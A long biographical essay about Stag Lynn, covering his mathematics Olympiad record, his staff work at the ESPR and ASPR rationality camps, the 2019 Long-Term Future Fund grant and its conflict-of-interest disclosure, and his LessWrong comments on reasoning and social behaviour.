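# Stag Lynn: independent researcher, 2019 Long-Term Future Fund grantee and co-author of the shallow reviews of AI safety

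## Mathematics Olympiads and rationality summer camps, 2015 to 2025

Stag Lynn is an independent researcher who came to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, through mathematics competitions and summer camps for gifted teenagers. In 2019 he received $23,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which uses donations to support work on risks to humanity's long-term future. Starting in 2023, he co-wrote surveys of AI safety research with Gavin Leech, who runs the research consultancy Arb. Readers are most likely to come across Lynn's name in these surveys.

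Two overlapping communities form the background to that career. One is effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its donors were among the main early funders of AI safety work. In NENO's *Our new member* (2024), Triin Teesalu, co-director of the Estonian EA group, explained that the movement measures how much good a person can do with one unit of time, skill or money. Two books published in 2015, by the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill, brought the idea to a wide readership.

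The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a web forum opened in 2009. Its members write about how human judgement goes wrong and how to correct it. Much AI safety writing also first appears there, and many people belong to both the rationalist and AI safety communities. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit, developed workshops based on the rationalists' interests, which train people to avoid known cognitive biases and form better mental habits. The camps Lynn attended are a version for teenagers, and their organisers still recruit students on LessWrong. FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* asked the forum's readers to apply or pass the link on to someone young enough.

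### The Olympiad record and the Latvian group

A mathematics Olympiad is a contest in which school pupils work on a few hard problems that require proofs. Lynn's results are recorded in a few lines of the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), its report on that quarter's grants. Alex Zhu, one of the fund's managers, wrote that Lynn had top finishes in various Latvian and European Olympiads while in high school, including a gold medal in the 2015 Latvian Olympiad in Mathematics. Oliver Habryka, another manager, also mentioned a "Galois" Olympiad. Neither gave scores or any year except that of the gold medal, and neither mentioned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the highest-level contest. Both were explaining why the fund had backed him, so they had reason to select his best results.

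Zhu also described how Lynn joined two other people in Latvia in an early attempt to set up a Latvian chapter of effective altruism. The three made a website in Latvian but got no further. Zhu did not say when this happened or why the effort stopped.

Latvia did eventually get a group, and its small size suggests how difficult the task was for the three who tried earlier. In a funding appeal on Manifund, *A group of latvian EAs have recently created an NGO*, the organisers reported 13 official members in a population of 1.9 million and said that volunteers did all the work. Fifteen people came to their introductory lecture in Riga in December 2024. Lynn is not among the three organisers named in the appeal. They planned to "remake" an existing EA Latvia website, which could be from the earlier attempt or a later one.

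### From SPARC to ESPR

The European camp began as a copy of an American one, the Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). Five AI researchers and safety advocates founded SPARC in 2012, according to *Teaching Today’s AI Students To Be Tomorrow’s Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018), an interview with its director, the mathematician Yan Zhang. SPARC invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students each summer. Most had already won mathematics or computing Olympiads, and Zhang thought more mathematics would do them little good. He thought they lacked practice in dealing with people and arguing productively, so he taught classes on social skills and sometimes led improvisation games. The instructors also taught the core ideas of effective altruism (EA) and, in 2016 and 2017, gave more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk (threats to humanity's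 survival or long-term prospects). Zhang said that "we don't push the students to become EA".

CFAR, which had helped to run SPARC, took the format to Europe in 2016 under the name EuroSPARC. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism, set aside $120,000 for an eight-day pilot with about 20 students and 10 instructors, or about $6,000 a student. In *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it thought CFAR's management fell below its usual standard for grantees, but that CFAR had already drawn talented people towards the causes effective altruists favour, especially the risks of advanced AI, and it wanted more of that. It believed EuroSPARC would probably not have gone ahead that summer without the grant.

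In 2017 the organisers renamed the camp the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), and they held it in the United Kingdom that year and the next. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, became director in 2019, and operations moved to a new body in Czechia. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, the team later added other camps and has run them all under the name FABRIC since 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $340,000 through CFAR in May 2017, according to Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* (2017), and another $510,000 once ESPR had separated from CFAR. It later announced a grant of $4,715,000, part of it for an alumni residency in London. FABRIC now credits another donor, Carina Initiatives, with keeping its camps free.

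ESPR takes students aged 16 to 19 from any country. About 30 students and a dozen staff spend ten days in an English country house, and teaching, food and lodging are free for students. Sessions cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, judgement under uncertainty, communication and AI. Classes fill only the mornings, according to *Principles and Generators of a Rationality Dojo*, by an instructor who has taught at these camps since 2017. The afternoons are open for activities organised by staff and students. Students in past years have given lectures, taught Go and persuaded the scientist Stephen Wolfram to speak to the camp online.

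The people involved have differed on how far all this amounts to recruitment for AI safety. ESPR (2021) listed AI safety as one of its six topics, alongside game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication styles and cognitive science, and FABRIC has since given AI a separate camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR). Davey overstates this focus by describing ESPR as "explicitly focused on AI risk". Open Philanthropy, the funder, was more direct, writing in *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* that it expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". It filed the later grants under building up the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks.

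The staff also disagreed about the camp's purpose. Owen Shen, who attended in 2016 and joined the staff in 2017, described the second camp in *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, published on LessWrong. He had wanted ESPR to produce people who would work on rationality and effective altruism, while some colleagues wanted a more playful camp where students could explore many ideas without being pushed towards any particular one. Because the mission statement was vague, everyone had signed up without settling the question, and they ended up arguing about it during the camp. Shen moved closer to those colleagues' view, deciding that the camp should get people thinking altruistically and that the rest were "merely nice-to-haves".

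He also estimated that about two-thirds of the students got something out of the camp, but that only about 17 per cent, some six people, gained a lot on the EA and rationality side, and most of those had known the ideas before they arrived. These are one organiser's impressions, backed by a survey but with no comparison group. Any argument that the camps produce AI safety researchers must account for that prior familiarity, because a camp that attracts teenagers already leaning that way will have impressive alumni whatever it teaches. *Write up*, an evaluation of ESPR, includes a participant's remark that the instructors might have led many students to consider options such as work on AI alignment, but the evaluator had to rely on CFAR's studies of its own workshops for hard evidence.

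### Lynn at the camps

The ESPR staff page lists Lynn as a 2016 alumnus and a member of staff from 2017 to 2021. He therefore attended the first camp, the EuroSPARC pilot, which had about 20 places. Like Shen, he went from student to staff within a year, and staff at a camp of this kind could do almost any job. In 2017 Shen helped with admissions, communications, logistics and looking after students. He complained that nobody had settled who was responsible for what, so tasks piled up on whoever first volunteered.

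ESPR lists Lynn as an instructor but does not list his classes. Habryka gave the fullest description of his work, crediting him with helping both ESPR and SPARC find and select strong participants and with suggesting curriculum changes that gave students more room to think for themselves. Shen had wanted something similar after the 2017 camp, where he thought the staff had put too much weight on learning and too little on doing. Neither man says whether Lynn's suggestions were a response to that complaint, and Habryka does not say when Lynn helped SPARC.

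ESPR does not list Lynn for any year after 2021, but he is listed on the 2025 team of ASPR, the Asian Spring Program on Rationality. ASPR was a sister camp held in Taiwan in February, with a similar curriculum taught in English. FABRIC first ran it in 2024, as its first camp in Asia, and dropped it from the 2026 programme. PAIR, FABRIC's AI camp, does not list Lynn among its past or 2026 staff, although the organisers had more names to announce for 2026. If the lists are complete, he taught at FABRIC's general camps but did not teach at its AI camp.

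Each camp published a short biography of him. ESPR's describes an independent researcher "looking into some wacky aspects of human behavior", who likes stories and late-night conversations and wants to map the human mind more for practical use than for deeper understanding. He or the organisers probably wrote it around 2021 and didn't update it, since it mentions nothing later and still calls him "a youth", while other entries on the same page mention events of 2025. ASPR's biography, from the 2025 camp, describes him as a "brain for hire" with side projects on games and on how a person differs from a country.

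The two entries suggest that Lynn worked for himself throughout, first on his own questions and later at least partly on other people's. Both mention an interest in human behaviour, but neither lists an employer, a client or a publication. The question about persons and countries resembles an active topic in AI alignment that Kulveit, ESPR's director, works on and calls hierarchical agency. It is roughly the study of agents made up of other agents, as a state is made up of people. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the ASPR entry describes the project in only half a line.

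Neither biography mentions AI safety, but that is weak evidence about Lynn's work. Other entries on the ESPR page do discuss AI. Kulveit's is about making AI serve human interests, and that of Neel Nanda, another instructor, begins with his job running an AI interpretability team at Google DeepMind. So Lynn, or whoever wrote his entry, could have mentioned AI safety and chose something else. But Mihály Barasz's entry on the same page mentions functional programming, rock climbing and pigeons and leaves out AI, though he directed FABRIC's AI camp in 2024, 2025 and 2026. These entries are a few friendly lines for teenagers and their parents, and a poor guide to what anyone does for a living. Lynn's later biography is incomplete, because by February 2025 he had already co-written a survey of the whole AI safety field.

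## The 2019 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund

The $23,000 grant paid for Lynn to spend a year improving his technical skills. A panel of unpaid managers with other full-time jobs recommended which applicants the fund should support. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that then ran the fund, had the final say.

The panel took applications in rounds. Each round was open to anyone for about a month, and Lynn's closed on 28 June. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), which covers the previous round, describes how the managers combined independent voting with discussion until they agreed. Each manager scored applications from −5 to +5, and the panel then discussed every application that at least one manager liked. The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote the public explanation for it, so readers generally get a supporter's case and learn of doubts only if the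 supporter mentioned them.

Lynn's grant was one of 13 in a round worth $415,697. The Long-Term Future Fund dates the payout to 31 August 2019, though a copy of its grants database lists it under July. The version of the write-up that the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) posted on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, has a total of $439,197, but the grants it lists add up to $409,197. Lynn received about 5.5 per cent of the money, somewhat less than the average grant of $32,000. Habryka estimated, "very roughly", that the round was 25 per cent less cost-effective than the previous one, but he did not single out Lynn's grant as a reason.

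### The plan for the year

Lynn planned to improve at programming, theoretical neuroscience (the mathematical study of how brains work) and game theory so that he could contribute to AI safety research. He also wanted to meet people who work on existential risk and help out at camps such as SPARC and ESPR. Funders call this an upskilling grant because it pays for learning rather than a specific piece of research. Zhu described the plan in his own words, so Lynn's application may have been more detailed than the public description.

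Zhu also mentioned two projects that Lynn "may pursue". One was to get certificates of impact working among effective altruists and people concerned with existential risk. A certificate of impact is a tradable claim to the credit for a good deed, which funders can buy after the deed is done.

Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 to write a safety manual for laboratories. A backer provides the $10,000 in return for 60 per cent of the certificate, and the researcher keeps the other 40 per cent. A year later many laboratories use the manual. One funder thinks it was worth $30,000, while another, with different priorities, thinks it was worth $20,000. The first funder buys the whole certificate for $25,000, which gives the backer $15,000 and the researcher $10,000. If the manual had been useless, the backer would have lost $10,000 and the funders would have lost nothing.

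Zhu hoped that certificates would help funders with different values to coordinate and would make it clearer who had contributed to a successful project. In the example, the second funder can see that someone else has paid for the manual and can spend its own money elsewhere. The 60/40 split also records who holds the credit. But the scheme needs funders who will reliably pay for work that already exists, and sellers who stop claiming credit once they have sold it. Zhu said little about these problems, which require persuading people as well as writing software. Lynn's own grant worked the opposite way, with the fund paying in advance for unspecified results and carrying all the risk.

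The other possible project was to work as an unpaid personal assistant to someone in effective altruism. Zhu did not name anyone, but required the person to be busy enough to need the help and productive enough to make it worthwhile. The fund would in effect have been paying for the assistant, so the value of the arrangement depended on whose time Lynn freed up.

### Zhu's case for the grant

Zhu considered Lynn smart, productive and altruistic. He cited Lynn's attempt to start a Latvian EA group and offer to take on major responsibilities at future ESPR camps as evidence of initiative. He thought Lynn would do more to reduce existential risk by developing his abilities and becoming part of the EA community than by finishing his undergraduate degree or taking a full-time job. Zhu was "not yet clear on what projects he will pursue", but thought the result would probably be very valuable. He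 argued that projects like impact certificates need someone with technical skills who can get things done, and that Lynn seemed to fit.

Most of this argument rests on the comparison with a degree or a job, which Zhu did not justify. A university can teach programming, neuroscience and game theory, and a degree is useful to fall back on if a career in AI safety does not work out. Zhu could have argued that a gifted student learns faster alone, or that people already working on AI safety were better guides to the field than any university course. But then it matters a lot whom Lynn would learn from, and Zhu did not mention a mentor. He also did not say what Lynn would have done without the money, so it is hard to tell how much the grant changed.

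Backing a person whose project was uncertain was normal for the fund. In the same round, Habryka recommended $30,000 for David Manheim, a policy researcher, although Manheim's proposed project did not excite him. He trusted Manheim to choose good projects, citing his doctorate, a published paper and a long habit of arguing in public. Habryka wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant without that public record. Lynn had a much smaller public record, so donors had to rely on what the managers knew of him privately.

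Zhu's two research grants in the round, to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Alexander Siegenfeld, also came with some outside checking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship and was to give him regular feedback afterwards, and its researchers were to evaluate a paper by Siegenfeld. Zhu named no outside assessor and set no test of success for Lynn's year.

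### The conflict of interest

When the fund made the grant, Lynn was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him. Zhu disclosed this himself, explaining that the arrangement lasted about six weeks and was part of Lynn's plan to meet people in the EA community and help where he could. To compensate, Zhu added an assessment by Habryka.

The disclosure matters because Zhu was both the grant's main advocate and Lynn's housemate. The odd jobs also resembled the unpaid help Lynn was thinking of offering to someone in the movement. Zhu did not say whether he expected more help from Lynn during the funded year.

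It is also unclear how Zhu voted. Managers were supposed to abstain from scoring applications where they had a conflict of interest, at least in the previous round. But they generally described a conflict in the public write-up when that manager's vote had affected the decision, so the disclosure suggests that Zhu did vote and that his vote affected the outcome.

Personal ties to grantees were common at the fund, whose managers belonged to the community they funded. Zhu disclosed such ties in three of his four write-ups that round. The chief executive of Roam Research, a note-taking company that received $10,000, was a friend and former housemate of his, and Siegenfeld had been a friend since their undergraduate years. Only Lynn's write-up included a second manager's opinion. In the previous round, Habryka had recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman, who lived in Habryka's group house. Habryka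 disclosed this and said it made him more hesitant, but the write-up included no assessment by another manager.

Such ties were more likely to matter because the managers were short of time. Habryka acknowledged in April that the panel had turned down some good plans because vetting the applicants would have taken a lot of work, and that this favoured people the managers had already dealt with. Two of the managers already knew Lynn, so an equally able stranger with the same plan would probably have had a harder time, though this does not show that Lynn was a poor choice.

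### Habryka's second opinion

Habryka reported "broadly positive impressions" of Lynn from past meetings and praised his ability to think independently about strategy. He gave no example, so outsiders cannot check this judgement. It is still relevant because someone planning to work for a year without a supervisor needs to be good at deciding what to work on.

Lynn's work on admissions and the curriculum at the camps is firmer evidence. Habryka also argued that because these camps were among the most cost-effective ways to interest talented people in the long-term future, Lynn must be good at choosing or improving projects. This inference is weaker because it depends on how much of the camps' success was due to Lynn, and because the evidence that the camps changed students' careers was thin. His camp work is a good reason to expect that he would be useful at more camps, which was part of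 the plan. It is weaker evidence that he would do well at AI safety research.

Habryka was not an independent referee, since he sat on the same small panel as Zhu, knew Lynn socially or through work, and had taken part in SPARC events himself. He had said in the spring that the panel would go from five voting members to four in the coming rounds. If it did, he and Zhu made up half of it. But Habryka was willing to criticise grants in public. In the same report he named the AI Safety Camp as the recommendation he was least sure of, and wrote that he might not have made three of the other grants if he had decided alone.

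Habryka's comments also cover only Lynn's abilities and past work. He did not discuss the size of the grant, the plan for the year or Zhu's claim that it would be better than a degree, all of which donors would want a second opinion on. An assessor from outside the panel, such as a researcher who might later have hired Lynn, would have been a stronger safeguard.

### Do Olympiad results predict good safety research?

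Habryka claimed that success in mathematics Olympiads is "one of the best predictors we have" of whether someone will make intellectual progress on the core problems of AI safety. For his reasons, he referred readers to an earlier grant to Misha (Mikhail) Yagudin. Commenters had argued at length about that grant when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) announced its spring grants on the EA Forum.

Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction about scientific reasoning, to about 650 competitors at two international Olympiads. In his write-up of that grant, Habryka argued that Olympiads select strongly for IQ and weakly for conscientiousness and creativity, and that the competitors were young enough to change their plans. When a commenter asked why the fund favoured mathematics over science or engineering,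 Habryka replied that the mathematics contests attracted the best people and that SPARC and ESPR could follow up with anyone who became interested. He also thought mathematical skill was a better sign of general intelligence and more useful for the technical problems of AI alignment.

Another commenter cited *Invisible Geniuses*, a 2018 study by Agarwal and Gaule. It found that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad are 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, than people with doctorates from the ten best American mathematics programmes. This is good evidence that the contest identifies future mathematicians. It is weaker evidence about Lynn, whose known gold medal came from a national contest. The Fields Medal is also awarded for mathematics, the subject of the contest, while AI safety research also requires other skills,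 such as programming and running experiments. Habryka gave no figures on how former Olympiad competitors had done in AI safety. His claim is most plausible for the theoretical work he valued most, which is aimed at clearing up basic confusions about how advanced AI systems would behave.

Most of the objections in the thread were about the books. A commenter called Morgan argued that the grant did not meet effective altruism's own standards of evidence, and that there were cheaper and more relevant options, including other books and a free talk by Peter Singer. Yagudin answered that the Olympiad organisers had read the novel and were willing to give it as a prize, but probably would not have given a book about effective altruism. Several people, including Habryka, thought it would be wrong to try to recruit teenagers into the movement at all.

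One of Morgan's objections is relevant to Lynn's grant. Morgan asked why, if the aim was to teach reasoning, one would start with Olympiad winners, who must already be good at it. Ben Pace, who helped Habryka write his grant explanations, replied that even very bright people often lack higher levels of thinking. At Oxford he had known students who could calculate very well but could not apply the mathematics or explain what they had done. Habryka agreed that Olympiad winners lacked some of the skills the novel teaches, and said he had seen this at SPARC.

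This defence of the books weakens the case for relying on medals. If many Olympiad winners lack the judgement that important problems require, a medal shows unusual ability but not whether the person will use it well. Habryka could accept this, since medals can be among the best available predictors and still be wrong about many people. But then much of the case for the grant depended on his favourable view of Lynn's strategic thinking, for which he gave no example.

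Morgan also wanted the fund to publish either solid evidence for a grant or a strong argument. Habryka replied that grantmakers should back whatever they think will be most effective, even when they cannot easily convey their evidence to others, and then explain as much of their reasoning as they can. Lynn's grant followed this approach closely. Its supporters explained why they believed in him, but donors could not check most of what they said.

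### Other grants for learning

The most similar grant in the round was $10,000 to Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate about to start the last year of a computer science and philosophy degree. Skalse wanted to improve at machine learning by reading research, repeating published experiments and building his own systems. The money would help pay for computing power, conferences and living in Oxford during the vacations.

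Skalse had already co-written a paper on mesa-optimisers, which are trained AI systems that pursue their own goals, which may differ from the ones their designers trained them for. Habryka thought it was probably the second most important piece of writing on AI alignment of the previous year, although he did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed. The fund gave Skalse less than half as much as Lynn, despite his stronger research record, but Skalse needed support during and between university terms, while Lynn needed to live on the grant for a year, and $23,000 comes to about $1,900 a month. The more important difference is that Skalse planned to study for AI safety research while finishing his degree, an option that Zhu's comparison left out.

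In the previous round the fund had given Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a doctorate. Lummis listed specific textbooks, a reading group, algorithms to program from scratch and a public index of safety papers. Habryka was still less confident in this grant than in any other he recommended that round, and he accepted less checking partly because the sum was small. His general argument for such grants was that people new to alignment need time to study and think, especially if an academic career would otherwise push them straight into making AI more capable. This argument applied less directly to Lynn, who was considering life outside university.

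A former CFAR instructor had asked for $20,000 to spend a year thinking about rationality and testing new projects. The fund's managers recommended the grant, then a revised version in the following round, but CEA refused the revision because it fell outside the fund's historical scope. Lynn's plan was also open-ended, but its stated goal was AI safety.

### What came of the year

Neither Lynn nor the fund appears to have published an account of what he learned or produced with the money. There is also no public sign that the fund renewed the grant, that he built a certificate scheme or that he worked as anyone's assistant. The second half of the grant year fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, which must have made it harder to meet people and run camps.

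The fund was not set up to follow up on its grants. Habryka had said in April 2019 that follow-ups would take more time than the managers had, and that he expected to look at past results when people applied for more money, so a grantee who never applied again would get no review. The managers soon had even less time to explain their grants. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, the report on the November 2019 round, Habryka apologised for short write-ups and promised longer ones. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020), he wrote that the longer ones had not appeared and that he was cutting back his work for the fund.

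The nearest thing to an outside evaluation of Lynn's grant is Sempere's (2021) *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, which covers the two previous rounds, November 2018 and April 2019. Sempere searched the web for the results of those grants. Of the 23 he rated, 11 had done as well as expected or better and six had disappointed. He found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. He at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The lack of a public report from Lynn is therefore weak evidence that the grant failed.

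Sempere also noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do succeeded more often. That would favour Lynn's plans for the camps over his plans for research. But only one grant in the sample was for upskilling, which is too few to show whether such grants generally work. Sempere also kept most of his individual ratings private to spare people embarrassment. The fund has not published a later assessment of its upskilling grants as a group.

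By then the fund was becoming much larger. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported 327 grants worth $12.16 million over 16 months. Fifty-two recipients had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, so someone could have received money again without appearing in the public lists.

Lynn's traceable work after 2019 consists of more camp work and, from 2023, the surveys of AI safety research. The camp work was part of the plan, but he had started it before the grant and might have continued without the money. The surveys fit the larger aim of contributing to AI safety, but they began four years later and no one has publicly linked them to the year of study.

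## Comments on LessWrong about reasoning and social life

From about 2018 to 2021, a LessWrong account called "Stag" posted eight short comments on how people reason and treat one another. The account later posted five more, all under the shallow reviews of AI safety research.

The account is very probably Lynn's, though it gives no full name. Stag is an unusual first name, and there is stronger evidence in the account owner's edits to a shallow review. The owner made these in answer to readers' comments, at one point adding a short summary and a link to a footnote. Lynn co-wrote those reviews, and a stranger with the same nickname could not have changed the text. The edits only show who was using the account years after the early comments, but nothing suggests that it changed owners.

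### Easy events, bad advice and a game show

In the oldest comment, probably from the first half of 2018 or earlier, Lynn asked for anecdotes about how "easy mode" events feel different from "hard mode" ones. The terms come from video game difficulty settings, so an easy-mode event is presumably one that requires little of attendees. Every easy-mode event he could remember had felt like a poor use of time, though he said this might be because he had encountered them only at schools and universities.

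The remark is somewhat relevant to Zhu's preference for the EA community over a university degree. Lynn seems to have already found some university events a waste of time, though he was not writing about courses.

His second comment responds to *Affordance Widths*, an essay that a user called ialdabaoth had posted by May 2018. The essay is about behaviour that people can do too much or too little of. In a job interview, for example, a candidate who is not assertive enough seems weak, and one who is too assertive seems arrogant. The safe range varies from person to person. Adam, one of five imaginary men in the essay, can be almost as assertive or as retiring as he likes because of his height, age and background. Charles has a narrow range and must watch himself constantly. For David, the levels of assertiveness that seem weak overlap with those that seem arrogant, so he is penalised whatever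 he does, and Adam's advice is no use to him.

Lynn thought that the vast majority of Adams would deny that the behaviour worked this way, or at least deny that they were Adams. He wrote that it is hard to recognise such an advantage in oneself, but that people would have to get better at it before they stopped giving useless or harmful advice. Another commenter suggested that Adam might miss his advantage because he thinks he is only being assertive, when he is also using a social skill that David lacks.

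That makes Lynn's point plausible, but he gave no examples, and the claim is hard to test because someone who denies being an Adam may be right. A later critic of the essay complained that it would help people rationalise their problems, and said David should look for an option that makes his level of assertiveness irrelevant. This objection concerns the people who receive the advice, so it doesn't affect Lynn's comment about those who give it.

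In his next comment, Lynn recommended *The Genius*, a South Korean game show that ran for four seasons from 2013 to 2015, as a case study in "adaptive memes in a competitive environment". Memes here are ideas and habits that spread by imitation. The contestants play strategy games against each other, and Lynn sorted them into copycats, innovators and bystanders, of varying ingenuity and honour.

Current Affairs' *A Show of Genius* (2020) recommended the programme for its characters and the pleasure of finding out whether an apparent airhead is really a schemer. The magazine said viewers need not follow every rule or calculation. Lynn was more interested in who invents a strategy and who copies it. A television show is a loose case study, since producers choose the players and edit the footage, but it lets viewers watch the same people adapt to each other over many episodes. None of these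 first three comments drew a reply.

### How many levels of "she thinks that he thinks"?

In August 2018 Andrew Critch, writing as Academian, argued in *Unrolling social metacognition* that everyday feelings often contain more layers of thought about other people's thoughts than anyone notices. His example begins with Alex leaving the milk out for five minutes. Bailey thinks this was bad, and Alex feels judged and concludes that Bailey is "a downer".

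After several such episodes, Charlie sees Alex treating Bailey as a downer, considers it baseless and decides that Alex is a snob. Bailey notices this and feels that Charlie is protective and welcoming. Critch then "unrolls" Bailey's feeling by replacing each label with the judgement behind it. In the unrolled version, Bailey approves of Charlie's disapproval of Alex's irritation at feeling judged by Bailey, and so on through six levels, down to the milk.

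He had used the technique to settle disagreements, usually by writing out the levels with the other person in a shared document. It had worked at least 30 times with at least seven people, though he warned that he had no systematic research to support it and that it might not work for others.

Lynn doubted the step involving Charlie. As he read the example, Charlie arrives late and reacts only to seeing Alex treat Bailey as a downer. To have the full chain in mind, Charlie would have to search unconsciously through everything Alex might have done to start the quarrel, and Lynn asked whether this was really the claim. He thought it a more serious problem that Bailey may believe Charlie has weighed the whole history and taken Bailey's side when Charlie has not, resulting in "a quagmire of false understanding".

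The user ESRogs replied that he "sort of" agreed, but that if Charlie knows what happened, Charlie's view of whether Alex was right might well depend on the full chain. This is true, but Lynn was asking about someone who turns up after the event, and ESRogs gave no answer for that case.

Critch came closer to an answer in a note he added to *Unrolling social metacognition* on 27 August. He wrote that no single person needs to hold all the levels in mind, because they are spread across the group. The six levels are needed to trace the feelings back to the milk. On that reading, Charlie doesn't need an unconscious search, and Lynn's first objection is much weaker. Critch did not say whether he had Lynn's comment in mind.

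The original post also partly made Lynn's second point. Critch imagined Charlie hearing about the milk later and deciding that Alex had been reasonable after all, leaving Bailey without the support he or she had counted on. Lynn put the danger more sharply, saying that the misunderstanding starts as soon as Bailey feels welcomed.

### Chakras and a missing apple

Lynn's next two comments, from some time between August 2018 and January 2021, are both about whether a belief predicts anything. The first answers a LessWrong user who was uneasy that several respected members of the forum had become interested in chakras, the centres of energy in the body that some Indian spiritual traditions describe. The user wanted the community to keep two principles: not to dismiss an idea because it is strange or low in status, and to require beliefs to "pay rent", meaning that they tell the believer what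 to expect. The user thought the forum was doing well on the first principle, was less sure about the second, and asked anyone who believed in chakras to propose a test.

Lynn, who described himself as not one of the "Old Guard", shared the unease. He suspected that topics like chakras and tulpas, which are imagined companions that seem to their creators to have minds of their own, held a lot of hidden value. He thought the right course for individuals seemed simple. They should investigate the subject if it appealed to them and report what they found. He had explored ideas close to tulpas himself, and later found that Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts, covered much of what he had been looking for. He wrote that it also made testable predictions, but did not list any.

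He found it harder to say what a community should do when its members' ideas fail such tests. Someone has to decide when to call an idea nonsense, and he expected to be a poor judge. He also did not know how to pick a better judge, except by general trust in a person's reasoning.

Nobody answered him directly, but another commenter, who had trained in yoga, offered a way round the problem. This commenter doubted that prana, the life energy of yoga theory, was real, but had found that the breathing exercises taught with it noticeably affected mood and body. The commenter suggested finding out which practices go with chakras and then seeing whether they help. A community can do this without appointing a judge. But it tests only whether a practice is useful, and a practice can work even if the theory behind it is false. People can also feel better because they expected to, so the community would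 still need someone who could tell a good test from a bad one.

In the second comment, Lynn discussed a set of models that someone had evidently presented as making no predictions. He suspected that they all made some, even if these were "not trivial to test". In his example, Alice has taken Bob's apple, and Charlie and Diana have different views of her. If a neutral party told Alice what she had done, Charlie would predict no real remorse, at most an offhand "sorry", and another small theft or imposition before long, while Diana would predict something else.

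The example shows how a quarrel about someone's character can become a question about what that person will do next. If Alice brings Bob a new apple and apologises, Charlie has to explain why. One episode would rarely settle the matter, since Alice might apologise to protect her reputation or stay silent out of embarrassment, and in real disputes a neutral party is hard to find. But Lynn claimed only that the predictions exist, and the example supports that.

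### Words with more than one meaning

The most philosophical comment is a response to Nora Ammann's *On the nature of purpose*, posted on 22 January 2021. Ammann summarises an exchange of letters between the philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Daniel Dennett about whether purposes are real. Both accept that natural selection produced living things without any plan. Rosenberg concludes that purpose is an illusion that science should give up. Dennett thinks purposes are real in the sense that matters, because people put their reasons into words and those words change what other people do.

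Part of Dennett's case is the "cryptographer's constraint". Composing a crossword with two complete and equally good solutions is very hard, and building two versions of Google Translate that disagreed but were equally good across all human languages would be far harder. So anyone who finds one reasonable way to decode a long enough message has, for practical purposes, found the only one. Dennett takes this to show that meanings are not arbitrary.

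Lynn objected that single words such as "awesome", "literally" and "love" plainly have several meanings. Context usually shows which one the speaker intends, but sometimes the context itself can be read in two incompatible ways. His examples were dog whistles, which carry a hidden message for some listeners, and phrases that people mistake for dog whistles.

He then tried to fix the problem by appealing to the speaker's intention, but people do not fully know their own intentions, as some broken promises show. Next he defined an intention as whatever outcome a person is working towards, knowingly or not. But he thought that by then he had conceded Rosenberg's claim that everything is "Darwinian all the way down". He ended by asking what he was missing.

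Ammann replied that Lynn's account of language seemed right to her. She wrote that Dennett would also agree that it is Darwinian all the way down, but that he, unlike Rosenberg, thinks purposes deserve to count as real because they can affect the physical world. Her reply answers the last step of Lynn's argument, since a person can accept the Darwinian account and still agree with Dennett.

That reply did not address the ambiguous words. When another commenter pointed out that a clever speaker can use language to cheat, she said that people acting in good faith also misunderstand each other and that language still works well enough. The same answer would apply to Lynn's examples. The constraint is a claim about large bodies of text, and dog whistles work because a single word or sly phrase gives the reader much less to check an interpretation against.

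### "Elemental"

Lynn's last comment before the shallow reviews, on Duncan Sabien's *Cup-Stacking Skills (or, Reflexive Involuntary Mental Motions)* (2021), was about a name. The post opens with three short videos of people stacking plastic cups, from a slow first attempt to a very fast performance. Sabien, who had taught at dozens of CFAR workshops, used them to illustrate mental skills that people have practised, often without meaning to, until they become reflexes. One reader gave the example of a habit of finding the reasonable side of whatever anyone said, which was usually valuable but had also led that reader to make excuses for abusive people.

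Sabien admitted that "cup-stacking skill" was not a good name, and several readers suggested others. Lynn had privately been calling people with such skills "elementals", as in "Frame-Breaker elemental". In fantasy games, an elemental is a creature made entirely of one thing, such as fire. He liked that the word suggests such a person finds it hard not to use the skill. But he thought someone could easily have two cup-stacking skills among many other traits, while an elemental of two kinds sounds like a mixture of those two things and nothing else. He also praised the way the post moved between the videos.

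Sabien answered that he often spoke of people as a certain "type" of Pokémon, and that listeners usually understood at once. He offered another nickname but did not discuss the drawback, which also applies to his own term. The drawback matters because Sabien wrote of slowly unravelling such a skill, and it is easier to imagine unravelling something a person has than something a person is.

### Openings that Lynn did not take

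In these comments, Lynn usually asked what a claim implied, such as a prediction about Alice or an unlikely amount of unconscious work by Charlie. He often said where he might be wrong, and twice he ended up with a question he could not answer. The camps' biographies of him mention the same interest in human behaviour.

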